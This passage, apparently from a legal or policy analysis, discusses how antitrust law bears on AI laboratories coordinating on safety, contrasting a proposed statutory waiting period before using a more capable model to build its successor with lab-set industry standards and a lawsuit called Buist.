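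*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, argues that fear of liability discourages useful cooperation between laboratories and that policymakers already have the tools to fix this. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), also on Lawfare, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. These positions are compatible, since guidance from antitrust agencies could make it safer to exchange test results while an agreed halt remained risky.

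The proposals of 30 November carry different legal risks for this reason. Amodei wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. If that became law, developers could slow down together by obeying it, without any agreement among themselves. OpenAI's proposal relies on standards the laboratories would set among themselves, and Diario TI notes that it gives governments no specific role. A developer that held back a model under such standards would be keeping a commitment to its competitors, which is what the plaintiffs in *Buist* say is illegal.
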